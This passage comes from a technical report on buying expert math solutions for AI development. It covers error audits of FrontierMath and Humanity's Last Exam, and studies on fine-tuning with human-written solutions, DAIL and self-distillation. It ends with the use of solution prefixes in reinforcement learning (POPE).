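The final count is higher than the one-third that Epoch AI announced in May, so either people found faults that the AI had not flagged or the AI review went on to flag more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", which fits with 92% of the faulty problems being repairable. A missing condition or a slip in the last line of a calculation takes a few words to fix, but until then a correct solution gets no credit. Tier 4 problems were harder to repair, and Epoch AI removed 14% of them, compared with under 2% of the others.

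Chance in sampling cannot explain the low early estimate. If 42% of the problems had been faulty and the second reviewers had noticed every fault, even a sample of 20 would have shown at most one faulty problem only about three times in 10,000. The problems may have become worse as the collection grew, or the later audit may have applied a stricter standard. If neither happened, the second reviewers caught only about one fault in eight. The problems they were checking can take a specialist days to solve, and even at eight hours each, solving all 350 again would take 2,800 hours. An error rate from a human audit is therefore best read as a minimum, unless the auditors solved the problems themselves.

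The faults also distorted Epoch AI's estimate of what models could do. In October 2025, it found that 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once by at least one model. It estimated that existing models would stay below 70% however often it ran them and, after allowing 10% for errors, that about 20% of the problems were too hard for them. GPT-5 had failed another 100 attempts at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, but a problem with a wrong answer key would also have gone unsolved. Epoch AI later changed or removed 43% of the problems in these tiers, so some that seemed too hard were probably just faulty.

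On version 2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI. All the models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed similar. A buyer who only wants to compare two models can therefore tolerate more faults than one who wants to know how much mathematics a model can do. A team that uses the answers as training rewards can tolerate the fewest, because the model learns from the faults.

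Outsiders could do little to help find errors, because Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems. Keeping the others private keeps them out of training data, but it leaves the people who hold them to find the errors. OpenAI funded the test and, as Epoch AI discloses, has exclusive access to part of it.

### Humanity's Last Exam: sound, repaired and uncertain

Humanity's Last Exam is public, so several outside groups have checked it. The research organisation FutureHouse audited the chemistry and biology items in 2025, and other volunteers followed. Together, these reviews found ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, and solutions that did not match the answers they were meant to justify. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit. It covered all 2,500 items and classed 668 as sound, 1,143 as repaired and 689 as uncertain.

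The team first split each item into the question, the reference answer and the author's written solution (the "rationale"). Outside specialists judged each part valid or invalid. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the reference answer, allowing for differences in rounding and format. These attempts gave independent evidence that an answer could be reproduced and drew attention to items on which models and people sharply disagreed, but they did not decide whether an item passed. Experts on the team then weighed both kinds of evidence and passed an item only if its question and answer both seemed free of problems. The 668 sound items passed this stage unchanged.

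Two expert teams worked independently on items that looked faulty but repairable. Each team fixed the question first, then the solution, then the answer, and noted every change. This order makes sense because a corrected question may have a different answer. Models suggested further changes and checked consistency, and the internal experts chose one of the repairs or combined them, with as few edits as possible. They did not count an item as repaired if saving it required changing what it tested.

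Having two teams repair a question independently has the same advantage as having it solved blind twice. If both teams add the same missing condition, the author probably had that condition in mind. If they add different conditions, the question had more than one reasonable reading, which the adjudicator would not have learned from a single repair.

Zhai and colleagues classify the faults into 19 types: five for the question, ten for the solution and four for the answer. A question can be ambiguous, rest on a factual error, lack a necessary condition, contradict accepted theory, or contain notation that changes its meaning. A solution can, for example, use circular reasoning, contain steps that contradict each other, or apply a theorem where it does not hold. An answer can be wrong, incomplete, too vague to check, or badly written.

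One chemistry question gave the wrong molecular masses, so no lipid could make up the stated total for three protein and three lipid molecules. The corrected masses leave 1,501 daltons for each lipid, which matches cardiolipin. A physics question about excitons (bound pairs of an electron and a hole) mixed up three different energies and arrived at a negative value for one that must be positive.

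A computing example is more debatable. The question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the pieces would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The reference answer was "less than 1", because the two jobs use slightly different calculations on the chip and rounding makes the results differ. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. But an engineer who ran the test might well see a figure just below 1, so the original answer was defensible. The problem may be that the question did not specify whether it meant the algorithm in theory or a run on real hardware, and rewriting the question would have been safer than changing the answer.

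Most of the faults in the reference answers that the team repaired were wrong answers, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. Among the mathematics items that did not pass the first stage, more had an invalid solution (65.9%) than an invalid answer (36.8%). Specialists wrote these solutions for a well-known exam and still made these errors, so a buyer who plans to train on worked solutions should expect to pay for a separate check of the steps.

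The repairs raised GPT-5.2's score from 33% to 43% on the items without images, and from 14% to 52% on the subset of these whose question or answer had changed. Dividing the overall gain by the gain on the changed items gives 26%, and the figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 give the same result. So, assuming the other items stayed as they were, the team repaired a faulty question or answer in about a quarter of the text-only items. This is well below the 46% of the whole exam that counts as repaired, probably because many of the repairs changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores.

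### Why "not verified" does not mean "wrong"

The 668 sound items make up 27% of Humanity's Last Exam, but the share with correct answers may be higher. An item could miss that group because its solution was clumsy, even if the question was sound and the answer right, or because the auditors lacked the expertise to judge it. Zhai and colleagues classed an item as uncertain when settling it would have required an outside authority, an unusual assumption or knowledge they did not have, or when their experts could not agree. They labelled each uncertain item with the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

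They also limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check a result independently. The poor results for engineering and the humanities therefore have little to do with the questions themselves. Among items in these two fields that did not pass the first stage, the auditors accepted only about a quarter of the questions as valid, but they marked most of the others uncertain rather than invalid. They could show almost none of the solutions to be wrong.

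The share of items with some fault therefore lies between 46%, if all the uncertain items are sound, and 73%, if all are faulty. A team testing models on the exam can report scores on the sound and repaired items and leave out the uncertain ones. It should sort its own questions into the same three groups. If reviewers can only accept or reject, they will reject items they do not understand, and the team will lose questions in the specialised fields where it has the fewest.

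*HLE-Verified* was written entirely by Alibaba employees, many of whom work on the company's Qwen models, and it includes Qwen models in its tests. That gives them a reason to settle doubtful cases in Qwen's favour, but the published scores show no obvious sign of this. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the full set. Four of the other six models in the main results gained more, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a competitor's model, gained the most.

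The audit could also be biased in favour of every model. The cross-checks drew attention to items on which models disagreed with the key, so the auditors were more likely to find wrong keys that had lowered models' scores than wrong keys that models had matched. Correcting only the first kind raises all the scores, which may account for some of the 7 to 10 points that models gained on average. The outside specialists screened every item, which limits this bias but does not remove it. AI-assisted reviews like the one of FrontierMath have the same weakness.

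Zhai and colleagues have published the revised items with a record of each change, so readers can check their neutrality for themselves. A developer that relies on the corrected exam can hire specialists with no stake in any model, give them a random sample of the repaired questions without the old or new answers, and compare their answers with both. The sample should include some items on which the models agreed with the original key, since neither disagreement from the models nor a change in scores would have revealed an error in those.

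## Training a model to imitate expert solutions

Once a second expert has confirmed a worked solution, a team can train its model to write similar solutions. Supervised fine-tuning does this in four steps.

1. A program joins the question to the expert's solution and splits both into tokens.
2. At each token of the solution, the model receives the question and the expert's text so far, and gives every possible next token a probability.
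3. The program looks up the probability of the token the expert actually wrote. The lower it is, the larger the penalty.
4. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty, and repeats the process, usually going through the whole set several times.

For a question $x$ and a solution $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the total penalty, or loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

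where $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers and $y_{<t}$ for the expert's text before token $t$. A token that the model gave a 90% probability adds 0.1 to the loss, and one that it gave 1% adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the model most where the expert wrote something the model would not have written. Sometimes that is the idea the model lacked, but it can equally be a turn of phrase, an unusual notation or a jump over three lines of algebra, and the loss treats them all alike.

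Training on a correct solution can make a model worse if the solution skips steps, because the model does much of its calculating in the text it writes. The derivation for $x^2 + 2y^2 = z^2$ contains the sentence "Two numbers with no common factor whose product is twice a square must be $2a^2$ and $b^2$ in some order". A mathematician can fill in the reason, but a model that learns to write such sentences learns to state results without working them out. Mendes and colleagues call these gaps "didactic shortcuts". In one of their examples, the human solution relies on an angle being acute without showing that it is.

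A finished solution also contains no wrong turns. During fine-tuning, the model always continues from the expert's correct text, so it isn't trained to detect mistakes and go back to correct them. When it works alone, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes.

### NVIDIA's 50 problems

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* is the most direct test of human solutions. In this NVIDIA study, former competition solvers revised their solutions to 50 problems three times, and the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with no special training in reasoning, on each version. For comparison, the team had the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview attempt each problem 512 times, then picked one correct trace per problem that was about as long as the human solutions.

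The test consisted of 256 problems from two American competitions held in 2024 and 2025. Each model made 64 attempts at every problem. The table gives the average share of correct attempts, and the share of problems on which the most common of the 64 answers was correct.

| Training material | Examples | One attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, version 1 | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
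| Human solutions, version 2 | 50 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human solutions, version 3 | 50 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human solutions, version 4 | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, revised by a model following instructions | 50 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Version 4, revised by a model that also saw 20 QwQ traces | 50 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Solutions from a non-reasoning model | 2,499 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| QwQ traces | 20 | 17.1% | 27.7% |
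| QwQ traces | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| QwQ traces with wrong final answers | 50 | 21.2% | 33.6% |
| None (Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger model) | – | 11.7% | 16.1% |

Qwen2.5-32B beat a model more than twice its size after training on 20 machine-written traces, but was far behind that model after training on 50 careful human solutions. Versions 2 to 4 of the human solutions labelled the phases, added simple cases and restored the order of discovery, but these changes did not raise the score.

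It is less clear whether the human solutions made the model worse. The closest figure to an untrained score in the main results is 5.4%, for Qwen2.5-32B with 20 of the QwQ traces in its prompt and no fine-tuning. The models fine-tuned on human solutions scored about the same or slightly lower, so the solutions may have taught the model nothing. The majority vote also gives little sign of damage. With version 1, the most common answer was correct on 15.2% of the problems, close to the larger model's 16.1%, so the model was still producing right answers among many different wrong ones.

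Training on traces with wrong final answers gave a score of 21.2%, and other sets of 50 traces in the same study, all correct, scored between 19.3% and 23.3%. Fifty examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics, but they can show it a way of working, such as trying something, checking it and trying again. A trace that ends in a wrong answer can show this as well as a correct one. The difficulty of the problems made little difference, nor did using ten problems with five traces each instead of 50 different problems. Longer traces helped a little.

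NVIDIA's team also deleted the ten most common phrases like "but wait" from the QwQ traces, and the score fell only from 19.3% to 18.7%. This may explain why adding "But wait..." to the human solutions in version 2 had no effect, since the phrase is useful only if the writer really was stuck.

The team's explanation is that several people wrote the solutions, each in their own style, while a model writes in one style. That is plausible but untested. Having one person write all 50 solutions would test it. Simonds and Lau came closest to such a test, with 100 spoken solutions that may have come from a single solver. Fine-tuning on them raised GPT-4o mini's score on competition problems from 6.7% to 18.9%, while fine-tuning on ordinary written solutions to the same kind of problem left it at 4% to 6%. But the test had only 30 problems, attempted three times each, so the gain amounts to 11 more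 correct answers out of 90. OpenAI's models had also expanded the transcripts, so the improvement may be due as much to their text as to the solver's.

The NVIDIA study has other limits. The writers were volunteers, there were only 50 examples, and training repeated each one 50 times. Two smaller models from the same family, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, didn't learn to reason even from the QwQ traces, so the findings rest on one base model. For a buyer of expert answers, the most important limit is the choice of problems. The team picked them at random from a forum, and QwQ could solve many of them most of the time. The experiment therefore shows that people are poor at demonstrating a reasoning style, but not whether a model can learn a missing idea from an expert's solution to a question it always fails.

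### Familiar text and correct text

QwQ and Qwen2.5 come from the same developer, so the traces probably also read more like the model's own text than the human solutions did. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much this matters. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on human solutions to MATH problems, and separately on solutions by the larger Gemma-2-27B. After training on the human solutions, the small model scored 17% on the test, the same as it had scored before training when given four examples in its prompt. Training on correct solutions by the larger model brought it to 23%, and training on solutions with wrong final answers brought it to 19%.

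The loss at the start of training measures how unfamiliar each text was to the model. It averaged 0.86 per token on the human solutions and 0.57 on the larger model's correct solutions, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 42% and 57%.

Chandra and colleagues then had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without adding any details. Gemma-2-9B scored 37% when trained on the paraphrases, 30% when trained on the original human solutions, and 34% when trained on the larger model's own correct solutions. The best training text combined a person's mathematics with a model's wording. Familiarity may not fully explain this result, since by another of the paper's measures the paraphrases were only about 3% less surprising to the model than the originals.

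Training on bad mathematics hurts a model even when the wording is familiar to it. Chandra and colleagues had the larger model write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma-2-2B's starting loss on them was low, at 0.59, but training on them lowered its score to about 8%. A mixture with a quarter of such solutions did about as well as the human text. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, training on correct traces brought the same model to 36%, while wrong ones brought it to only 16%. Solutions with a wrong final answer are useful when most of their steps are right. In a small sample the team read closely, six of ten wrong-answer solutions by Gemma-2-27B had only minor problems, while four of its ten right-answer solutions were fundamentally flawed.

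A model's own text may be better training material than a stronger model's. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports better results from training on traces the target model wrote than on traces from the more capable DeepSeek-R1. This is difficult to apply to questions the model cannot solve, because it has no correct traces of its own to learn from.

### DAIL: having the model rewrite the solution

Mendes and colleagues try to get around this by having the model rewrite the expert's solution in its own manner. Their method, DAIL (Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning), uses three copies of the same model. Training changes only the student, which sees just the question. The teacher is a frozen copy that also sees the expert's solution. The third copy, which the paper calls the negative reference, is also frozen and sees only the final answer and a list of intermediate results.

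The first stage produces the rewritten solutions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without long reasoning traces, the teacher only has to solve the problem as if for the first time, taking no step for granted. The resulting traces were on average about four times as long as the human solutions. With Qwen3, a reasoning model, the teacher kept mentioning the reference solution despite instructions not to, and it corrected itself less often than usual. The student and teacher therefore write Qwen3's traces together. The student proposes each token, which stays if the teacher gives it a probability of at least 80%. Otherwise the teacher picks the token.

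Suppose the teacher would continue the argument with "so" 85% of the time and start a remark about the reference solution 15% of the time. The student, which has never seen a reference solution, proposes "so" 90% of the time. The remark now appears only when the student proposes something else and the teacher then chooses the remark, which happens 1.5% of the time (0.10 × 0.15). The rule is stricter than the word "mixing" suggests, because the teacher chooses alone whenever it gives no token a probability of at least 80%. The trace therefore never moves far from what the teacher would have written.

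The rewritten traces have a fault of their own. The teacher knows where the argument has to end up, so it sometimes forces a step to reach a known result. In one example, it ignores the irrational part of an expression because the rest gives the right answer. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the student to do the same. The second stage therefore uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the student towards the teacher and pushes it away from the negative reference:

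$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,r)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \Big( D_{\text{KL}}\big(M_\theta(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t}) \,\|\, M_{\text{T}}(\cdot \mid r_{<t})\big) - \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(M_\theta(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t}) \,\|\, M_{\text{NR}}(\cdot \mid r_{<t})\big) \Big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r$ the rewritten trace and $r_{<t}$ the part of it before token $t$. $M_\theta$, $M_{\text{T}}$ and $M_{\text{NR}}$ are the next-token probabilities of the student, the teacher and the negative reference. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all questions and traces.

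For the question about counting the triples with $1 \le z \le 10$, the negative reference would receive the answer 36 and a list of numbers such as 10, 20, 4 and 16. It would tend to write "there are 20 triples with $y = 0$ and 16 others, which makes 36", with no proof that the list is complete. The loss discourages sentences that are much more probable for the negative reference than for the teacher.

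The push is gentle. If one token could be fitted in isolation, the student's best choice would be proportional to

$$M_{\text{T}} \left(\frac{M_{\text{T}}}{M_{\text{NR}}}\right)^{\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$$

and with $\gamma = 0.1$ the exponent is 1/9. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to begin a justification or to jump to the result, and the negative reference jumps 90% of the time. The student would then justify the step 56% of the time instead of 50%. A long solution contains many such choices, so a small shift at each one can add up.

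### What DAIL gained

Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 417 competition problems it had failed in all 32 attempts, then tested it on three other sets of problems.

| Test | Problems | One attempt: before | One attempt: after | 128 attempts: before | 128 attempts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 100 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
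| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |

The training produced no gain when the model had one attempt at each problem, so it would not help someone who needs a single reliable answer. With 128 attempts, the model solved 29 more of the 560 problems at least once. This makes the training more useful to a team that can check many attempts, or that plans to follow it with reinforcement learning, which needs at least one correct attempt to reward.

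The alternatives did worse at 128 attempts. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions left the model below its untrained score, although it did very well on the 417 training problems. An older method called STaR, in which the model sees only the final answer and writes its own explanation, also left it below its untrained score. Reinforcement learning on the same 417 problems changed little. Reinforcement learning on more than 40,000 other problems raised the single-attempt AIME score to 12.0%, the best of any method, but lowered the 128-attempt score to 41.7%. This training seems to have made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve while reducing the range of problems it could solve.

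Most of the gain came from imitating a teacher model that had been given the solution. The contrastive loss contributed less than its prominence in the paper suggests. On BeyondAIME, training towards the teacher alone raised the number of problems solved in 128 attempts from 41 to 44, and also training away from the negative reference raised it to 46. Training towards the negative reference lowered it to about 38.

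The team trained Qwen3 on the 669 Olympiad proofs, which ordinary reinforcement learning cannot use because they have no final answer to match. The trained models did about as well as the untrained ones while using half as many tokens. However, the tests cut off the reasoning at 512 to 4,096 tokens, and Qwen3 can write tens of thousands without a limit. Part of the gain may come from more concise reasoning, which matters less when the limit is higher.

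Mendes and colleagues also report that solving Olympiad proofs helped Qwen3 on GPQA Diamond, the four-option science questions. At 4,096 tokens, its score with 128 attempts rose from 93.4% to 96.0%. But a model that guessed at random would find nearly every answer in 128 attempts, so this score mostly measures how varied the answers are. With one attempt, the score fell from 55.1% to 54.7%. DAIL did not change Qwen2.5-7B's total score on a set of hard medical questions.

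DAIL also needs a model that can follow the expert's argument. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, solved 24% of the BeyondAIME problems in 128 attempts both before and after training. A version already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces improved from 45% to 57%. A team should therefore try the method on a few dozen existing solutions before paying for hundreds.

### How seeing the answer can spoil the reasoning

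In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's reasoning changes when it can see the answer. They took 100 problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved in some, but no more than half, of its attempts. They then showed the model different amounts of a correct solution and counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" in its reasoning.

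| What the model saw | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| The write-up and all the reasoning behind it | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model could see everything, it wrote short, confident text. Words expressing doubt fell from 14 per 1,000 tokens to fewer than five, so the shorter length alone does not explain the drop.

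Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct traces of each extreme kind. Training on traces it had written unaided changed its score on the 2024 AIME little, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on traces it had written with the full solution in view cut the score to 20.2%. The model had learned to write as if it already knew the solution, which it did not have during the test.

To test whether the loss of doubt was a cause and not just a symptom, the team penalised the same words during reinforcement learning. The answers became shorter and worse, though both changes were smaller than before. This doesn't necessarily contradict NVIDIA's finding that deleting such phrases hardly matters. A trace with "but wait" deleted still contains the second attempt that followed, whereas a penalty on the words discourages the model from making one.

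Training on short, confident traces does less harm when the questions are of only a few kinds. In a chemistry set with six main types of problem, training with the solution in view improved the scores and shortened the answers. The harm appeared when the training questions were varied and the test contained unfamiliar ones, which is usually the situation for buyers of expert mathematics.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much seeing an answer reduced a model's uncertainty about each next token. The reduction would be large if the model was justifying the answer it had seen rather than working it out. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end removed the answer's words from the text but increased this hidden dependence on it, perhaps because the model had to keep track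 of what it was avoiding. The DAIL teacher works under a similar instruction, which may be one reason its traces needed further treatment.

Peng and colleagues had the model first write an outline, with entries such as "calculate the ratio" but no values, and then write the reasoning from it. Models trained on these traces scored up to 10 points higher than models trained on traces with a hidden answer. But the questions came from a public chat site and another model wrote the answers, so the method still needs to be tested on expert mathematics.

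A team can also limit how often the model that writes the training traces sees the correct answer. Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) compared ways of making traces for three small models in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*. Always giving the trace-writing model the answer and asking for an explanation made the results worse. Letting it try alone, and showing it the answer only after a mistake, raised the average score from 51.6% to 52.5%. That gain disappeared when the trained models had less room to reason, so the safer conclusion is that correcting mistakes did no harm.

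### Whether the solution has to match the question

All these methods assume that the teacher is useful because it can solve the problem the student is working on. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*. In the method they studied, the student writes an attempt, a frozen copy of the model that is given a solution assigns probabilities for each token of the attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. For the test, they instead gave the frozen copy the solution to a different problem, with a note that it was not a hint.

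Using solutions to other problems did no harm. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B scored 28.5% before training, 45.0% after training with the matching solutions, and 55.8% after training with the mismatched ones. Mismatched solutions gave the highest score in eight of nine comparisons across three models and three tests. But the teacher still needed to see worked solutions in mathematics. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the student's AIME score fell from 23.2% to 1.2% when the teacher saw no extra material, and to 18.7% when the teacher saw only the final answer. Replacing the mathematical solutions with physics ones also worked poorly, and many of the resulting answers repeated themselves endlessly.

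A worked solution therefore seems to help partly by showing the teacher what good mathematical writing looks like, and any sound solution can do that. This weakens the case for paying $1,000 for the solution to one particular question. But Ichihara and colleagues did not limit their training to questions the model always failed, and they ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off, so the model already had unused ability that training could bring out. Their results also conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who used a related method on the same model in the same mode and found that its AIME score fell from 25% to 23%.

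The swap would be an easy and useful test of DAIL. A team could shuffle the 417 solutions so that none matched its question, repeat the training, and see how many of the 29 extra problems the model still solved. If it solved nearly all of them, published solutions to old problems would be enough for this kind of training, and there would be no reason to commission new ones.

### Which parts of a solution to pay for

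The evidence is strongest for the expert's choice of method. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the final write-up was 640 tokens long, about the length of an ordinary worked solution, yet it raised the success rate from 30% to 78% and left the model's self-checking nearly intact. For Qwen3, Mendes and colleagues cut off every rewritten trace after 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, because the traces had usually covered the approach by then. The teacher could use later details of the proof, but the student never trained on them directly.

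A short statement of the method may sometimes be enough. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a full solution, the name of a strategy, a method-independent description of the problem, the problem's category, or the answer alone. The best choice varied with the task and the student's size. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites work in which structured guidance did better than a full trace. An expert can summarize the key idea in two sentences in a few minutes, so a buyer should ask for a summary with every solution and try both the summary and the full solution.

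It is also worth paying experts to give the reasons that connect one result to the next, since a model got worse when trained to imitate text based on results without those reasons. Experts can skip routine algebra if a capable model will expand the solution, but they should justify any step that another specialist might question.

A final answer alone gives a model little to imitate, though it is useful for filtering. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a second model to write the reasoning that leads from a question to its known answer, and kept a trace only if it led the original model to that answer. On Countdown puzzles that the original model solved at most a quarter of the time, its single-attempt score rose from 8% to 19%. The gains on school word problems were smaller. Korman attributes the difference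 to the form of the answers, since a Countdown answer is a whole arithmetic expression, which reveals how to reach it, while the answer to a word problem is one number. The experiment used a very small model, but the idea is easy to apply. The formula for all solutions of the equation would give a model much more information than the number 36.

There is little reason to pay experts to write out their hesitations and checks. Doing so brought no benefit when NVIDIA's volunteers tried it, and a model can add these in its own style. Experts can better use their time to get the mathematics right. A model can learn a way of working from solutions with some wrong steps, because it already knows most of the mathematics. But on a question it always fails, it has no correct attempts of its own to counter an error in the expert's solution.

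## Using expert answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers doesn't require the model to copy a person's writing. Each of its attempts at a question earns a reward $r$ of 1 for matching the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The dominant method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the attempts with one another and gives each an "advantage":

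$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

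| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A lone success gets the strongest push, which helps if it contains a new idea and does harm if it was a lucky guess.

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the standard deviation is zero and the formula gives 0/0. Programs by convention then set every advantage to zero, and the model learns nothing from the reference answer, which an expert may have spent a day finding. Even if the model has a 1% chance of solving the question on each attempt, 92% of groups of eight will contain no success.

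*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on a public set of mathematics problems that developers often use for training. The model failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems. The paper also tested several ways to get more correct answers without outside help. Rewarding less predictable text and allowing larger updates after a rare success both made the model's writing increasingly random without helping it solve more problems. Training directly for pass@k also failed, because it still needs at least one correct attempt.

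### Starting the model partway through a solution

An expert's worked solution can help the model produce the missing successes. The model receives the question and the opening of the solution, called a prefix, and finishes the problem itself. The program rewards the result as usual. If two of eight such attempts succeed, those two again have an advantage of 1.73, and the model can learn from the attempts.

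Giving a model a prefix of the expert answer works only if the model can complete the solution from there. On Bogdan's cubic equation, a prefix containing the elliptic-curve method would have produced rewards for GPT-5, but the other two models would have needed a longer prefix or a different kind of help.

POPE, short for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, applies the idea in three steps.

1. The team cuts each solution at evenly spaced points and has the untrained model try to finish from each cut. It keeps the shortest prefix that leads to at least one correct answer. If none does, it uses a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
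2. It adds an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops.
3. It trains on equal numbers of questions with and without their prefixes. The model never learns to reproduce the prefix, only to write what follows.

A short prefix leaves more of the work to the model. If the prefix contained nearly the whole solution, the model could earn the reward by doing only the last line of arithmetic, which would teach it little about the question.

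Prefixes also make it more important to check the solution. If a reference answer is wrong and the model never matches it, ordinary training wastes computing time but doesn't teach the model anything false. With a prefix from the same faulty solution, the model can reach the wrong answer and be rewarded for it.

Qu and colleagues tested POPE on 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The table gives scores on these training problems and on two school competitions from 2025, AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

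| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | HMMT, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Imitating the full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Imitating the prefix and a correct completion by the model | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |
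| Ordinary, with 1,000 easier problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| POPE, with 1,000 easier problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Imitating the solutions worked poorly, as it did for NVIDIA and for Mendes and colleagues. It left the model well below its untrained score on AIME, and reinforcement learning after imitating the prefixes and completions did not make up the loss. The same solutions were still useful as starting points.

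Ordinary reinforcement learning did much better than the zero in the advantage table would suggest. The model had failed 128 times on every problem, but it got 0.6% of its later attempts right, so it could occasionally solve some of them. Over a long training run, these few successes gave the method something to reinforce. Some unsolved questions may therefore still be useful to a team that has only reference answers, though training on them may require a great many failed attempts.

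The prefixes mattered most when the training set also contained easier problems, as most real ones do. Ordinary training then concentrated on problems the model could already partly solve, an effect known as ray interference, and the model's one-attempt score on the hard problems fell from 13.6% to 2.2%. With POPE, the score fell only to 14.0%. After training on the mixed set, the two methods were level on AIME, and POPE led by about three points on HMMT, roughly one problem in a 30-problem competition.

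### Why the skill carries over to the bare question

The model won't be given a prefix in use, so training has to improve its answers without one. Qu and colleagues explain how training with prefixes can do this. On a hard question, the model can succeed from some intermediate points in a solution but seldom reaches them. A prefix starts the model at one of these points, and training teaches it to finish from there. Without the prefix, it then only has to reach such a point by itself. For Bogdan's equation, a model that had learned to finish from the elliptic curve would need to reach that curve in just one of its eight attempts.

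Reasoning models make this easier because they revisit earlier steps. While continuing from a prefix, the model may restate the problem, recheck the opening or try a different start, so it also trains on text close to what it would write without the prefix.

The team tested this explanation by changing the instruction to tell the model to use the partial solution without repeating or referring to any of it. Scores with the prefix rose, but scores on the bare questions fell. This supports the explanation and suggests that even an instruction to continue concisely would be a mistake.

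It is uncertain how much of this success is due to human experts. Qu and colleagues describe the solutions as coming from humans or another "oracle", and one of the two they print came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other, which they label as human, concerns the smallest set of distinct numbers in which each is a sum of $k$ others. It contains no example to support its claim that $k+4$ numbers are enough, and its one sentence ruling out smaller sets has no proof. Its bold headings and vague assurances look more like a model's work than a mathematician's. POPE therefore shows that partial solutions help, but not what a careful expert solution would add.

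### Prefixes that come from models

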